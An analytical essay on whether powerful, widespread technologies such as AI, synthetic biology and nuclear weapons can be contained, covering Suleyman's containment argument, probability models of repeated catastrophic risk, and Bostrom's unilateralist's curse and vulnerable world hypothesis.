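# Whether powerful, widely available technology can be contained, and how its accidents compare with Chernobyl and Bhopal

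## What containment means and when it has failed

In debates about dangerous technology, containment means the ability to monitor, limit, control and, if necessary, shut down a technology. Governments try to contain nuclear weapons through treaties and inspections, biologists keep pathogens behind sealed doors and filter the air, and chemical companies hold toxic gases in tanks and pipes. Since about 2023, politicians and executives have also used the word for artificial intelligence. Some writers hold that once a powerful technology is cheap and widespread, every attempt to contain it must eventually fail. People usually illustrate such a failure with three industrial accidents: the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, which hurt hardly anyone; the release of poisonous gas from a pesticide plant at Bhopal in India in 1984, which killed thousands; and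 the explosion of a reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986, which spread fallout over much of Europe.

The worry predates the terms now used for it. Joy (2000), then chief scientist of the computer firm Sun Microsystems, warned in *Why the future doesn’t need us* that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would bring "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" within reach of individuals and small groups, who would need no large facilities or rare materials. The astronomer Martin Rees (2003), in *A planet on the brink of oblivion*, imagined millions of people each able to set off a doomsday machine, so that one person's irrationality or error could kill everybody. He added that such an unstable situation may never arise.

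This report uses "containment" in the sense given by Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010 and later became chief executive of Microsoft AI. *The Coming Wave* (Suleyman and Bhaskar, 2023) defines it as "the ability to monitor, curtail, control, and potentially even close down technologies". The book's "containment problem" is technology's tendency to spread widely in waves and to have effects, some of them harmful, that nobody can predict or control. An extract from the book, *Technology’s unintended consequences require a "containment" solution. But how?* (Suleyman, 2023), adds that the ability has to exist at any stage of development or deployment, and that containment sometimes means stopping a technology from spreading in the first place. The word once referred to the American policy of limiting Soviet expansion, and people now mostly hear it in connection with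 nuclear power, according to *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (Axios, 2023).

This is a demanding standard. Nobody could now shut down printing or the internal combustion engine, so both are uncontained by this definition, but no sudden catastrophe followed from that. Showing that containment of a technology has failed in Suleyman's sense is therefore not enough to show that anything terrible will happen.

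### Suleyman's argument

Laid out as steps, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Almost every foundational technology gets cheaper and easier to use, and then spreads.
2. Once it has spread, its makers can neither foresee nor steer its effects.
3. AI and synthetic biology (the design of new organisms or the redesign of existing ones) are harder to hold than earlier technologies.
4. Competition between states, profit and the open culture of research all work against restraint.
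5. Containment therefore looks impossible. But the consequences of going without it are so grave that people have to make it possible.

Suleyman (2024), in *Containment for AI*, gives two examples of how technologies spread. In the 1440s Europe had one printing press, Gutenberg's in Mainz; fifty years later it had about 1,000. Carl Benz had sold 69 cars eight years after inventing the first practical automobile in 1885, and a little over a century later there were more than two billion internal combustion engines. Such examples are weak evidence for a law about "foundational" technologies, because a technology that governments suppressed early, or that never found buyers, would hardly be called foundational. A list of foundational technologies will therefore consist mostly of ones that spread. A fairer test of the law would include technologies that states did hold back.

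The second step rests on cases where inventions had effects their makers didn't intend. Thomas Edison meant his phonograph for recording people's thoughts and helping the blind, but most buyers wanted it for music. Refrigerator makers didn't intend to damage the ozone layer with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). These cases show that inventors are bad at predicting the effects of their inventions, but not that nobody can act once the harm is known. CFCs are in fact a counterexample, because governments banned them. Suleyman himself notes in *AI can be an extraordinary force for good* (2023) that cheaper and safer alternatives existed, which partly explains the ban.

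Suleyman and Bhaskar argue that four features make the new technologies harder to contain. The technologies are "omni-use", with countless purposes for one tool, they improve unusually fast, they are asymmetric, so that a small actor can do outsized damage, and they increasingly run without human direction. The most alarming illustration comes from a seminar that Suleyman attended shortly before the Covid-19 pandemic. A professor showed that machines for making DNA to order had fallen in price to a few tens of thousands of dollars and could fit on a bench in a garage, and concluded that a single person probably "has the capacity to kill a billion people". Others in the room objected that such diseases were surely hard to make, or that someone could restrict access to the databases and the hardware. Suleyman treats these replies as a symptom of "pessimism aversion", a reluctance to look at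 dark possibilities. He may be right about their reluctance, but that does not answer their objections, and the claim about a billion people depends on how hard it is to turn a DNA sequence into a working weapon.

The step about incentives is the strongest of the five. Suleyman grants that regulation is essential, but says it does not stop determined criminals, prevent accidents, offer a substitute for the money to be made, or remove a state's strategic reasons for staying ahead of its rivals. He writes that "advantage and control point in opposing directions", because a government wants protection both from the technology and from other governments that have it.

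The opening chapter ends by saying that containment "is not, on the face of it, possible", and yet "must be possible". It argues that containment is necessary but doesn't prove that anyone can achieve it. In *It's imperative* (2023), Marketplace put it to Suleyman that he was arguing for containment while also arguing that it was to some extent impossible, and he answered, "Yes, exactly." His dilemma is that "sooner or later" a powerful generation of technology leads to catastrophe or to dystopia. The dystopia might come from containing technology too strictly, with governments watching everyone all the time to keep dangerous tools out of the wrong hands. The book closes with ten steps by which societies might avoid both. Mitcham and Fuchs thought the policy proposals were the most problematic part of the book, and a reviewer for Air University, the US Air Force's centre for professional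 education, called most of the steps "grandiose and largely unattainable".

The book also contains a softer and arguably better version of the argument. Suleyman suggests asking whether a technology serves one purpose or many, whether it is physical or software, how fast its price is falling, whether good substitutes exist, whether it gives states a large strategic advantage, whether it favours attack or defence, and whether making it requires scarce machines, materials or skills. The answers for a fighter jet are very different from those for a transistor. If the answers vary between technologies, then some technologies are easier to contain than others for identifiable reasons, and "seemingly immutable law" is too strong a description of the pattern.

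### Spread, leaks and runaway systems

Suleyman's definition covers at least three separate abilities, which people lose in different ways.

Containment of spread means keeping a technology out of the hands of most people, firms or states. Nuclear weapons are the usual example of success, since only a handful of states have them eight decades after the first test. An open-weight AI model is the opposite case, because its developer publishes its parameters, the numbers set during training that determine its behaviour. Anyone with enough hardware can then copy, run and alter the model, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

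Physical containment means keeping a hazardous substance, organism or process inside its plant, laboratory or test environment. It failed in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military plant and killed at least 66 people.

The remaining ability is control over a running system, which means the operators can keep it within the limits they have authorised and stop it promptly when it exceeds them. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a self-copying program onto the early internet. It multiplied far faster than he had intended and clogged thousands of computers, and he had no way to stop it.

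Any one of these kinds of containment can fail while the others hold. Anthrax leaked at Sverdlovsk although very few governments had anthrax weapons. Printing spread to every country, but it had nothing to leak. The inventor Ray Kurzweil agreed with Joy about the power of self-replicating technologies and argued in *Promise and Peril* (2000) that their development was inevitable. He still recommended ethical guidelines and responsible oversight, which makes sense only if people can manage a technology even after it has spread everywhere.

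Suleyman slips between these meanings when he discusses nuclear weapons. He calls them "at best a very partial and uneasy exception" to the law that everything spreads, citing new states trying to build them, the thousands of warheads still deployed, and a long record of accidents and close calls. Only the first concerns spread. A bomber crash in a country that already has the bomb is frightening, but it doesn't increase the number of countries that have it.

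When more people own a technology, there are more places where something can go wrong. Whether accidents increase also depends on how often each owner has one, and that rate can change. If the number of owners grows tenfold while each owner's yearly chance of an accident falls to a twentieth of what it was, the expected number of accidents halves. Such a decline is plausible, since Suleyman and Bhaskar themselves observe that fewer planes crash than in the past, even though aircraft have spread. Anyone who argues that a dangerous technology will lead to disaster because it is cheap has to explain why it would not follow the same path.

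### How containment fails, and how badly

Four routes lead to failure.

- **Accident.** Equipment breaks down, or several small faults combine, without anyone intending harm or making a plain mistake. In January 1961 an American B-52 bomber broke up over North Carolina and two hydrogen bombs fell from it. Neither produced a nuclear explosion.
- **Error.** Somebody does the wrong thing by mistake. Suleyman's list of nuclear lapses includes material that disappeared in 2017 from the car of a US government employee, where somebody had left it.
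- **Misuse.** Somebody uses the technology deliberately to cause harm. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States.
- **Loss of control.** A system acts outside what its operators authorised, and they cannot promptly stop it. Morris's program is a small and early case.

Real events tend to fall into more than one of these categories. Morris ran his program on other people's machines without permission, which is a kind of misuse, but it multiplied so fast because he had misjudged a setting, which is an error. The categories are still useful because they call for different remedies. Better machinery prevents accidents but does not stop a poisoner. The spread of a technology also affects them differently. It raises the risk of misuse directly, since any new owner may want to do harm, while its effect on accidents depends on the number of sites and the care people take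 at each.

Some of the harms that Suleyman lists fit none of the four. CFCs cooled refrigerators as intended, and the damage to the ozone layer came from years of ordinary use. Antibiotic resistance also built up through ordinary use. Slow harms are serious, but they leave time to notice and respond, and we can learn little from them about the chance of a sudden disaster.

Writers on containment also confuse failures of different sizes. The smallest is a leak, in which something gets out but few people or none suffer. Wide spread means that very many people or states now have the technology, whether or not anyone has come to harm. A disaster has many victims, as at Bhopal. Sverdlovsk, with its 66 dead, falls somewhere between a leak and a disaster. Civilisational devastation, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in his thought experiment about easily made weapons, means that at least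 15 per cent of the world population dies or global GDP falls by more than half for over a decade. No technology has yet done this. We can estimate the frequency of devastation from the frequency of leaks only if we also know what fraction of leaks could grow that large. Rees has been careful to distinguish between sizes of failure. In a talk that the New Statesman (2014) printed, he recalled that he had not expected humanity to wipe itself out, but had thought it would be lucky to avoid devastating setbacks.

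### What "eventually" can mean

In its weakest sense, "containment must eventually fail" means that failure is certain given unlimited time. This is true if the yearly chance of failure never drops below some fixed level above zero, however small. The claim is compatible with ten thousand years without a failure, so no stretch of history could refute it, and it gives a government very little reason to choose one policy over another this decade.

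A bolder claim is that failure is likely within a stated period. Rees has made several such claims. His book *Our Final Century* put the odds that present civilisation would survive the century at "no better than 50-50", an estimate that Crispin Tickell quoted and doubted in *A darker future for our pale blue dot*. Rees also bet the psychologist Steven Pinker that bioterror or "bioerror" would cause a million casualties in a single event, within a six-month period beginning no later than the end of 2020; UnHerd put the stake at $400. Dated claims are useful because they can turn out wrong, but this one was hard to settle. When Rees (2021) returned to the bet in *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker*, six months after the deadline, he and Pinker had still not agreed on a winner, because nobody could establish whether the Covid-19 pandemic had begun with a laboratory error.

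The last possible reading is that failure is likely unless something specified changes. A warning like this isn't proved false if people heed it and the disaster never comes. This reading fits Suleyman's book best, because he proposes ten steps towards preventing failure, which would be pointless if he thought it certain, although his phrase "sooner or later" sounds like a claim about unlimited time. He still needs to say which changes would be enough.

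Evidence on containment includes probability models, thought experiments, case studies, accident counts and the conduct of AI systems. Anyone weighing it has to ask exactly what claim it supports: which ability fails, by which route, how badly, and what "eventually" means. Much of the evidence supports a narrower claim than the people citing it suppose.

In an interview with Marketplace, Suleyman gave the basic reasoning behind many of the stronger arguments that AI can't be contained. In 2023, he said, about 20 organisations in the world could train powerful AI models. If 200 million people can do so within a decade, he argued, at least one of them will take the risk of tinkering with a self-improving system. That conclusion depends on how likely each person is to take the risk, and on whether that likelihood stays the same as the number of people grows.

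## Probability models of repeated risk

Suleyman's remark about 200 million people is an informal version of a calculation that other writers on catastrophe make explicitly. They take a small chance of disaster, repeat it over many years or many people, and multiply. People dispute only the numbers that go into the calculation.

### A constant hazard

Let p be the hazard rate, meaning the probability of failure in a given year if none has happened before, and suppose that it never changes. The chance of getting through one year is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through n years is

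(1 − p)^n

If the chance of failure is p each year, independent of other years, the chance of going n years without a failure is (1 − p)^n. For any p above zero, this shrinks towards zero as n grows. At 1 per cent a year, the chance of lasting a century is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent, which leaves about a 63 per cent chance of at least one failure.

| Yearly hazard | Failure within 10 years | Failure within 100 years | Failure within 1,000 years | Years until failure is as likely as not |
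|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% | 6,900 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% | 690 |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.99% | 69 |
| 3% | 26% | 95% | over 99.99% | 23 |

Failure is certain in the long run in every row, but someone born today would probably live to see it in the bottom row and probably not in the top row.

Martin Hellman, a Stanford electrical engineer best known as an inventor of public-key cryptography, has applied this reasoning to nuclear deterrence for decades. His late-1980s essay *Nuclear War* compares deterrence to Russian roulette. Someone who plays with a six-chambered revolver has a one in six chance of dying at each pull of the trigger. With 600 chambers, he can expect to live a hundred times as long. If he plays every day, however, he will still eventually die, and he has roughly a 5 per cent chance of dying in the first month. Hellman argued that every small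 war, false alert and drunk custodian of nuclear materials is like a pull of the trigger on a gun with very many chambers. The United States alone had 3,703 low-level false alerts in 1979 and the first half of 1980. Over a century, he wrote, these small probabilities "make nuclear war virtually inevitable".

He concluded that only an end to "the mentality of war" would remove the inevitability. Halving the world's 50,000 warheads would not be enough, he argued, and neither would scrapping all of them, because people would still know how to build more.

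Hellman judged policies by whether they change the outcome in the limit, which seems a poor test. Suppose that halving the arsenals cut the yearly hazard from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. War would remain inevitable in Hellman's sense, but the chance of it within a century would fall from 63 to 39 per cent. Hellman's essay opens with a gambler who doubles his stake after each loss and so is bound to come out a dollar ahead eventually, and Hellman points out that this works only if the gambler has unlimited money. His argument that war is inevitable also assumes unlimited time, so forecasting the risk over the next century still requires an estimate of p.

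### Hazards that change

If the yearly hazard p varies, the chance of surviving is the product (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃) and so on. When every yearly hazard is below 100 per cent, the chance of never failing is above zero exactly when the hazards add up to a finite total, so failure is not certain if the hazard falls fast enough.

If the yearly chance of failure starts at 1 per cent and falls by 5 per cent of its value each year (to 0.95 per cent, then about 0.90), the yearly chances add up to 20 per cent over all future time, and the chance of never failing is about 82 per cent. Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues (1989), in *The Probability of Nuclear War*, worked out the general case for a starting probability and a yearly reduction. If the yearly probability falls by the same proportion every year, the eventual probability of war stays below 1, whatever the starting point. It goes to 1 if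 there is no reduction, or if the reduction itself shrinks at a constant rate.

The dwindling case is probably more realistic for many safety programmes, because they make the easy improvements first. Suppose the first year's improvement is 5 per cent, and each later improvement is 5 per cent smaller than the one before. An annual hazard of 1 per cent then levels off at about 0.36 per cent. Failure is again eventually certain, and the chance that it has happened reaches 50 per cent after roughly two centuries.

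Whether containment is certain to fail eventually can matter little in practice. Suppose the chance of failure is 1 per cent in the first year, 1/2 per cent in the second, 1/3 per cent in the third, and so on. The sum of these chances grows without limit, so failure is eventually certain, but it grows so slowly that the chance of surviving a million years is about 87 per cent. A government that achieved such a decline would have solved its problem for every practical purpose, even though containment must eventually fail.

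Nobody can reduce the hazard to civilisation to zero. Asteroids large enough to cause extinction strike with a probability of about one in 100 million a year, a level that Hellman regards as acceptable. The important questions are how far the hazard falls and how soon, and people can answer them only by measuring accidents in laboratories, reactors and aircraft over time.

Risk can also change sharply over time. In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) studied false alarms under a policy of launch on warning, in which a state fires its missiles when its sensors report an attack, before any warhead lands. Using data from NORAD, the North American air defence command, they concluded that a false alarm severe enough to trigger a strategic attack would occur in about half of lengthy crises. On that estimate, most of the danger comes in a few weeks of crisis, and states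 could reduce it by having fewer crises or giving up the policy. They recommended dismantling missiles with short flight times and improving communication between the superpowers.

Hellman accepts that the danger is uneven. In a later chapter, *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, he guessed that the worst month of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 contained more than a tenth of all the nuclear risk in 66 years. He still uses a constant rate for the future, because nobody knows when the next such month will come. This is reasonable as long as crises arrive at random and become neither more nor less frequent, since the long-run survival probability then depends only on the average rate. But Hellman has since revised the rate. *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hellman, 2022) put the danger at one pull of the trigger every fifteen years before Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and one a year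 during the war. If each pull carries the usual one-in-six chance of nuclear war, the yearly hazard rose from about 1.2 per cent to 17 per cent. Four years at the higher rate would make nuclear war slightly more likely than not.

### Where the numbers for nuclear war come from

In 2008 Hellman reported that he had been unable to find any study estimating how often deterrence fails, and offered a preliminary figure of his own. A full-scale nuclear war through one particular mechanism had, he thought, a probability between 0.02 and 0.5 per cent a year. The mechanism was a crisis involving Cuba. According to *Chance of nuclear war is greater than you think* (2009), he broke it into steps:

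- An event that could start a crisis happens at a rate of 6 per cent a year.
- It grows into a major crisis 33 per cent of the time.
- A major crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon 10 to 50 per cent of the time.

Multiplying these figures gives a 0.2 to 1 per cent chance per year that one weapon is used. The range for full-scale war is lower, which is consistent with a further 10 to 50 per cent chance that the first use escalates.

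Nuclear engineers routinely break a catastrophe into steps, which helps because some of the steps have happened and their rates can be estimated. Hellman had only three events to start from: the American missiles in Turkey from 1961, a renewed blockade of Cuba that Washington threatened in the 1980s, and the missile defences planned for eastern Europe in the 2000s. Three events in about fifty years gives a rate of 6 per cent a year, but a true rate anywhere between about 1 and 18 per cent could easily have produced three. Only the missiles in Turkey led to a major crisis, and three cases are too few to reliably estimate how often such events do.

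His later chapter uses a cruder method. He argues that a hazard of 10 per cent a year is too high, because the world has gone 66 years without nuclear use since the Soviet arsenal became large, around 1955. He considers 0.1 per cent too low because it would mean that present policies could run for about a thousand years without much chance of disaster, yet at the past rate that period would include about fifteen crises like the one over Cuba, at least one of which would probably end in war. He concludes that the hazard is around 1 per cent a year, by which he means between a third of a per cent and 3 per cent. For a child born today with 85 years to live, that range means a lifetime risk between 25 and 92 per cent.

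The lower limit depends almost entirely on how dangerous the Cuban crisis was, and those involved disagreed about that. President Kennedy put the odds of war "somewhere between one out of three and even", while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put the risk of a nuclear exchange at one in 100. At one major crisis per 66 years, the yearly risk is at least 0.5 per cent on Kennedy's lower figure and 0.015 per cent on Bundy's. A thousand years would include about fifteen such crises. On Kennedy's lower figure, the probability that at least one leads to war is above 99 per cent. On Bundy's figure it is 14 per cent, so a thousand years of deterrence no longer looks absurd.

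Hellman replies that participants did not know some of the worst facts. American destroyers dropped practice depth charges on a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to a member of the crew, the captain ordered the men to arm the torpedo before another officer talked him out of using it. American officials who favoured invading Cuba also didn't know that the Soviet forces there had battlefield nuclear weapons. These facts count against Bundy. But Hellman derives a probability of about 25 per cent from the submarine incident by noting that one of the two officers concerned wanted to use the weapon, and an argument between two men can't really support a percentage. I think his work makes a hazard of 1 per cent credible without ruling out one ten times smaller. Even a small hazard deserves attention, because one chance in 500 a year comes to nearly one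 in six over an 80-year lifetime, as Hellman pointed out in *Rethinking National Security*.

### What a clean record proves

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war in the 81 years since Nagasaki. Defenders of deterrence take comfort from this record, which is real evidence but rules out only high hazards. If the yearly probability of use were a constant p, the chance of 81 years without use would be (1 − p)^81. That chance falls below 5 per cent when p exceeds about 3.6 per cent, so the record rules out higher yearly hazards at 95 per cent confidence. A common shortcut, dividing 3 by the number of years, gives 3.7 per cent. The record is consistent with a yearly hazard of 3 per cent as well as with a hazard of zero.

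The record therefore can't settle the dispute between people who think deterrence will last for centuries and people who expect it to fail within a lifetime. It would take about 300 years without a failure to bring the limit down to 1 per cent, and about 3,000 to reach 0.1 per cent. Estimating next year's hazard from such a record requires an assumption about which hazards were plausible beforehand. Laplace's rule of succession treats all values between 0 and 1 as equally plausible and gives one in 83, or about 1.2 per cent. That is close to Hellman's estimate, but the agreement is weak evidence because few people ever thought a yearly hazard of 90 per cent was as plausible as one of 0.1 per cent.

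Near misses can reveal risks that a count of crashes would miss. Hellman's example is the supersonic airliner Concorde, which had a perfect safety record until July 2000, when a tyre burst on debris and ruptured a fuel tank, the fuel caught fire and the plane crashed. Concorde had made so few flights that this single accident turned it, statistically, from the safest airliner in the world into the most dangerous. Before the crash, its tyres had been failing ten to a hundred times as often as those of slower aircraft, and more than a tenth of Concorde's tyre failures had pierced a fuel tank.

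Near misses are also somewhat reassuring, which people who list them tend to leave out. If a state had twenty serious nuclear scares and none led to war, then by the same calculation as before, the chance that a scare of that type leads to war is probably below 14 per cent. A long list of scares shows that things often go wrong, but also that something has stopped them every time. Calculating the hazard requires both the number of scares and the fraction that would end in disaster, and nobody knows that fraction.

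One objection to any argument from a clean record is that survivors will always find a history without a catastrophe that killed everyone. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argued in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that people who rely on observed frequencies will therefore systematically underestimate the frequency of catastrophes that destroy observers. Tegmark and Bostrom had made a similar point in 2005. They wrote that if intelligent life takes 4.6 billion years to appear, Earth's survival for that long doesn't let us reject, with 99 per cent confidence, the hypothesis that a typical planet's neighbourhood is sterilised every thousand years.

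Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, disagrees, and his reply is easiest to follow through his example of a supervolcano. Before each generation there is an unknown chance P of an eruption, and each eruption has a known chance Q of sparing life on Earth. Someone in the nth generation looks at the geological record and finds k eruptions, none of them fatal. For any particular sequence of eruptions and quiet periods, the probability of that history is

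P^k × (1 − P)^(n − k) × Q^k

The last factor doesn't contain P, so it doesn't affect the estimate of P. The best estimate is k divided by n, as it would be for a coin of unknown bias. Thomas agrees that if we take survival for granted, the observed frequency suggests that the true rate is somewhat higher. But survival is itself evidence of a low rate, since a high rate would probably have ended the sequence earlier, and the two effects cancel.

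The main question is whether people may treat their own existence as evidence. Thomas compares two stories about fishing. A woman whose net has six-inch holes learns nothing about small fish from catching only large ones. But if somebody designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, she can infer from the size of the holes that there are no small fish. She could not have caught a small fish in either story, so that fact alone can't decide what she should conclude. I find this persuasive. Even if Thomas is wrong, the objection to using a clean record as evidence is weak for nuclear weapons, because most conceivable nuclear wars would leave survivors who could record them. The objection is stronger for pathogens that would kill everybody. Even there, discarding the record would leave us ignorant of the hazard and would give us no reason to think it high.

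### Many holders

Hellman's model treats the world as one gun. If a dangerous technology is widespread, it's more natural to count the people who hold it. A model from 2019 does so with two quantities. E is the number of people or groups who have some means of ending civilisation, and P is the yearly chance that any one of them triggers it. If all of them decide independently and every trigger works, the chance that civilisation survives y years is

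(1 − P)^(E × y)

Each holder in each year counts as one trial, so the exponent is the number of holders times the number of years. When P is small, the expected lifetime is about 1/(EP), and the median lifetime, by which half of all such civilisations would have ended, is about 0.7/(EP).

The model's author had biotechnology in mind and estimated E from PubMed, the database of biomedical papers, where about 180,000 people had written five or more papers on genetic techniques. P describes psychology and society, and for this the author had no comparable data. The results depend on it completely:

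| Yearly chance per holder (P) | Yearly hazard with 180,000 holders | Median survival |
|---|---|---|
| One in ten million | 1.8% | about 39 years |
| One in 100 million | 0.18% | about 390 years |
| One in a billion | 0.018% | about 3,900 years |

The published conclusion is that human civilisation has a median survival time of decades to centuries, even on optimistic assumptions about people. But that median rises from several decades to about 5,000 years if the average geneticist's assumed yearly chance of destroying the world falls from one in ten million to one in a billion. Few readers will have a firm opinion on which figure is right.

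Experience couldn't settle the question in time either. By the rule of dividing by 3, it would take 30 million person-years without an attack to show that P is below one in ten million. With 180,000 holders, that is 167 years, and showing that P is below one in a billion would take nearly 17,000. The holders would also need to have had the means to attack throughout that time. Today the count of 180,000 measures experience with genetic techniques, and writing five papers about them doesn't give anyone a civilisation-ending weapon. The peaceful record of geneticists so far could mean either that they don't want to end the world or that they lack the means.

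The model was meant to help explain the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that the galaxy seems to have so many suitable planets but shows no sign of other civilisations. After 80 times the median lifetime, only about one civilisation in 10^24 would remain, since 2^80 is roughly 10^24. *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox* (Cooper, 2013) had proposed a simpler version, in which every civilisation that reaches the space age soon works out its own genetic chemistry and is then destroyed when some individual designs a pathogen that kills everyone. Such explanations work only if the hazard stays high in practically every civilisation, even those that develop good defences. Yet Cooper also discusses ways humans might prevent bioterrorism. If prevention can work here, it can presumably work elsewhere, and the lack of visible civilisations then needs another explanation. That lack is also weak evidence about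 human prospects, because we would see the same thing if life hardly ever began.

Several assumptions in the formula deserve a closer look, and they don't all err in the same direction.

The table assumes a fixed number of holders. If E grows while P stays constant, the hazard rises. In the table's safest row, where P is one in a billion, the median survival time drops from about 3,900 years to about 81 if the number of holders doubles every ten years. By then there would be 48 million holders, which is hard to imagine for trained geneticists but easy for users of a program. This is the strongest argument for worrying about cheap technology, provided that P does stay constant.

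The model gives every holder the same P. Its author claimed that spreading P around its average always lowers the chance of survival, which is true when P differs between holders. If two people each have a 10 per cent chance of triggering disaster, the chance of survival is 81 per cent. If one has no chance and the other has a 20 per cent chance, it is 80 per cent. When the probabilities are very small, this effect almost disappears and survival depends almost entirely on their sum.

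Uncertainty about one rate that all holders share has the opposite effect. Suppose P is equally likely to be one in ten million or one in a billion. Putting the average of the two into the formula gives about a 0.01 per cent chance of surviving a thousand years. The correct method is to calculate the chance of survival for each value and average the results, which gives 42 per cent, nearly all of it from the possibility that P is low. An analyst who uses a single middling value for P will therefore overstate the danger over long periods, perhaps enormously.

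Attacks that copy one another or arise from the same ideology come in clusters. For a given average number of attacks, clustering leaves more years with none, which raises the chance of avoiding a first attack. Multiplying probabilities as if each person decided independently underestimates that chance.

The model assumes that every trigger works, but in practice an attack might fail, or vaccines and quarantine might stop it. If one trigger in a thousand succeeds, the median at the most dangerous setting in the table rises from 39 years to about 39,000. The world would also see, on average, 999 failed attempts before the one that ended it. I think this matters more than the arithmetic, because governments would be unlikely to keep the same laws, laboratories and defences after the first few. They might learn the wrong lessons, but assuming a constant hazard makes sense only if nobody learns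 anything. The people in the count of 180,000 would also do much of the defensive work, so a larger E could make each attack less likely to succeed.

### Holders who mean well

People with good intentions can still release a dangerous technology. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) considered a group in which everyone wants what is best for the world and any member can act alone. They called this problem the unilateralist's curse. In one of their examples, scientists accidentally create a form of HIV that spreads through the air. Most of them think the discovery is too dangerous to publish, but one disagrees and makes it public by mentioning it at a conference.

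In their model an action has a true value V, which is negative if the action does harm. Each of N people estimates this value with some random error, and acts if the estimate comes out positive. Call q the chance that one person wrongly judges a harmful action to be good. Then the chance that at least one of them acts is

1 − (1 − q)^N

which is the repeated-risk formula again, with people in place of years. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve, and the harm is as large as one standard deviation of those errors, i.e. about the size of a typical mistake. One person then goes ahead 16 per cent of the time. With four people, the chance that somebody does is about 50 per cent, and with twenty it is 97 per cent. Nobody in the group is biased or selfish. The most optimistic member decides for everyone, and the larger the group, the further its most optimistic member is likely to be from the truth.

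Bostrom and his co-authors give real cases. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each kept the secret. Staff at the *Progressive*, an American magazine, thought that nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War, so they pieced the mechanism together and published it. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a grazier, imported one or two dozen wild rabbits to Australia for hunting. Many others could have done so but hadn't. The rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland.

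They propose that people in this position be slower to act alone. They could hold a vote, defer to an existing institution, or demand a larger expected benefit. In one version of the model, two people should each act only if the estimated value exceeds 0.54 standard deviations, and four people only if it exceeds 1. American microbiologists followed something like this rule in 1974, when they stopped recombinant DNA research until they could agree on guidelines. The moratorium held until they met at Asilomar in California the following February, which shows that everyone in at least one profession could hold back for some months even though any of them could have defected.

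Bostrom and colleagues raise an objection to their own argument. Much of what we now call progress came from people who ignored the majority. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote among the officials with access to them. They answer that we may remember the successes better than the failures, and that strong pressure to conform may once have offset the unilateralist's curse. Both answers are plausible, but we can't determine from either how cautious a scientist should be today.

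The size of the harm matters a great deal for containment. With the same bell curve, if the action is three standard deviations bad instead of one, it takes about 510 people before the odds of somebody acting reach one half. At five standard deviations, it takes about 2.4 million. These figures are only a guide to the pattern, because real misjudgements are surely more extreme than a bell curve allows, and people who read the same papers make the same mistakes. A handful of well-meaning people is enough to make an action likely when it is mildly harmful or its effects are disputed. If nearly everyone can see that it would be a catastrophe, honest error becomes a much less likely cause, and the risk comes mainly from people who understand the outcome and want it.

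## Bostrom's thought experiment about easy weapons

Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. They can do little as long as mass destruction takes a state's budget and thousands of workers. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) asks what would happen if mass destruction became cheap, and begins with a historical event that might have gone differently.

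On 12 September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read in a newspaper that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms as "moonshine". Annoyed, he went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. An atomic bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom supposes instead that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery, arranged in a particular way, had been enough to make one.

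Szilard would have tried to keep this secret. But to persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the secret. Few would have stopped without an explanation. Meanwhile, physics would have advanced until any inventive science student could work it out.

Suppose the American government then bans nuclear physics outside secure laboratories. It has to close every university physics department without explaining why. The dismissed physicists speculate about the hidden danger, some guess it, and somebody reveals it to impress a colleague or publishes it in protest. Even if no American talked, scientists abroad would make the same discovery.

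Confiscation is the last resort. No society can give up metal, but a government could ban glass and seize batteries. Even then, pieces of glass would lie around for years and some people would hide their batteries. Extortionists, nihilists and the merely curious would destroy many cities in the meantime. The survivors would live without glass or electricity, among informers and police raids, and the authorities might execute on the spot anyone they caught with forbidden materials. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build a bomb, and the danger returns if civilisation recovers.

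Bostrom may be too pessimistic about secrecy. Szilard persuaded some physicists to hold back work on fission, and Bostrom concedes that a completely successful attempt to suppress a discovery might leave no public trace. Evidence from biology supports his pessimism better. In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2019), Lewis, Millett and colleagues argue that existing security practices are poorly suited to dangerous information, which increasingly matters more than dangerous materials. Bostrom says that scientists' dispute over whether to publish research on bird flu drew more attention to the results than quiet publication would have.

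Confiscation fails in the thought experiment because Bostrom chose ingredients that every household owns. The uranium and plutonium in real bombs are scarce, which is a large part of why so few states have nuclear weapons.

### What the hypothesis says

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, people will at some point attain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation "extremely likely", unless civilisation "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". That condition, which he takes to describe the present world, has three features:

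- **Limited preventive policing.** States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even when more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes the act.
- **Limited global governance.** The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states, particularly when vital security interests are at stake.
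- **Diverse motives.** Many people and states act largely from self-interest, and a few belong to the apocalyptic residual.

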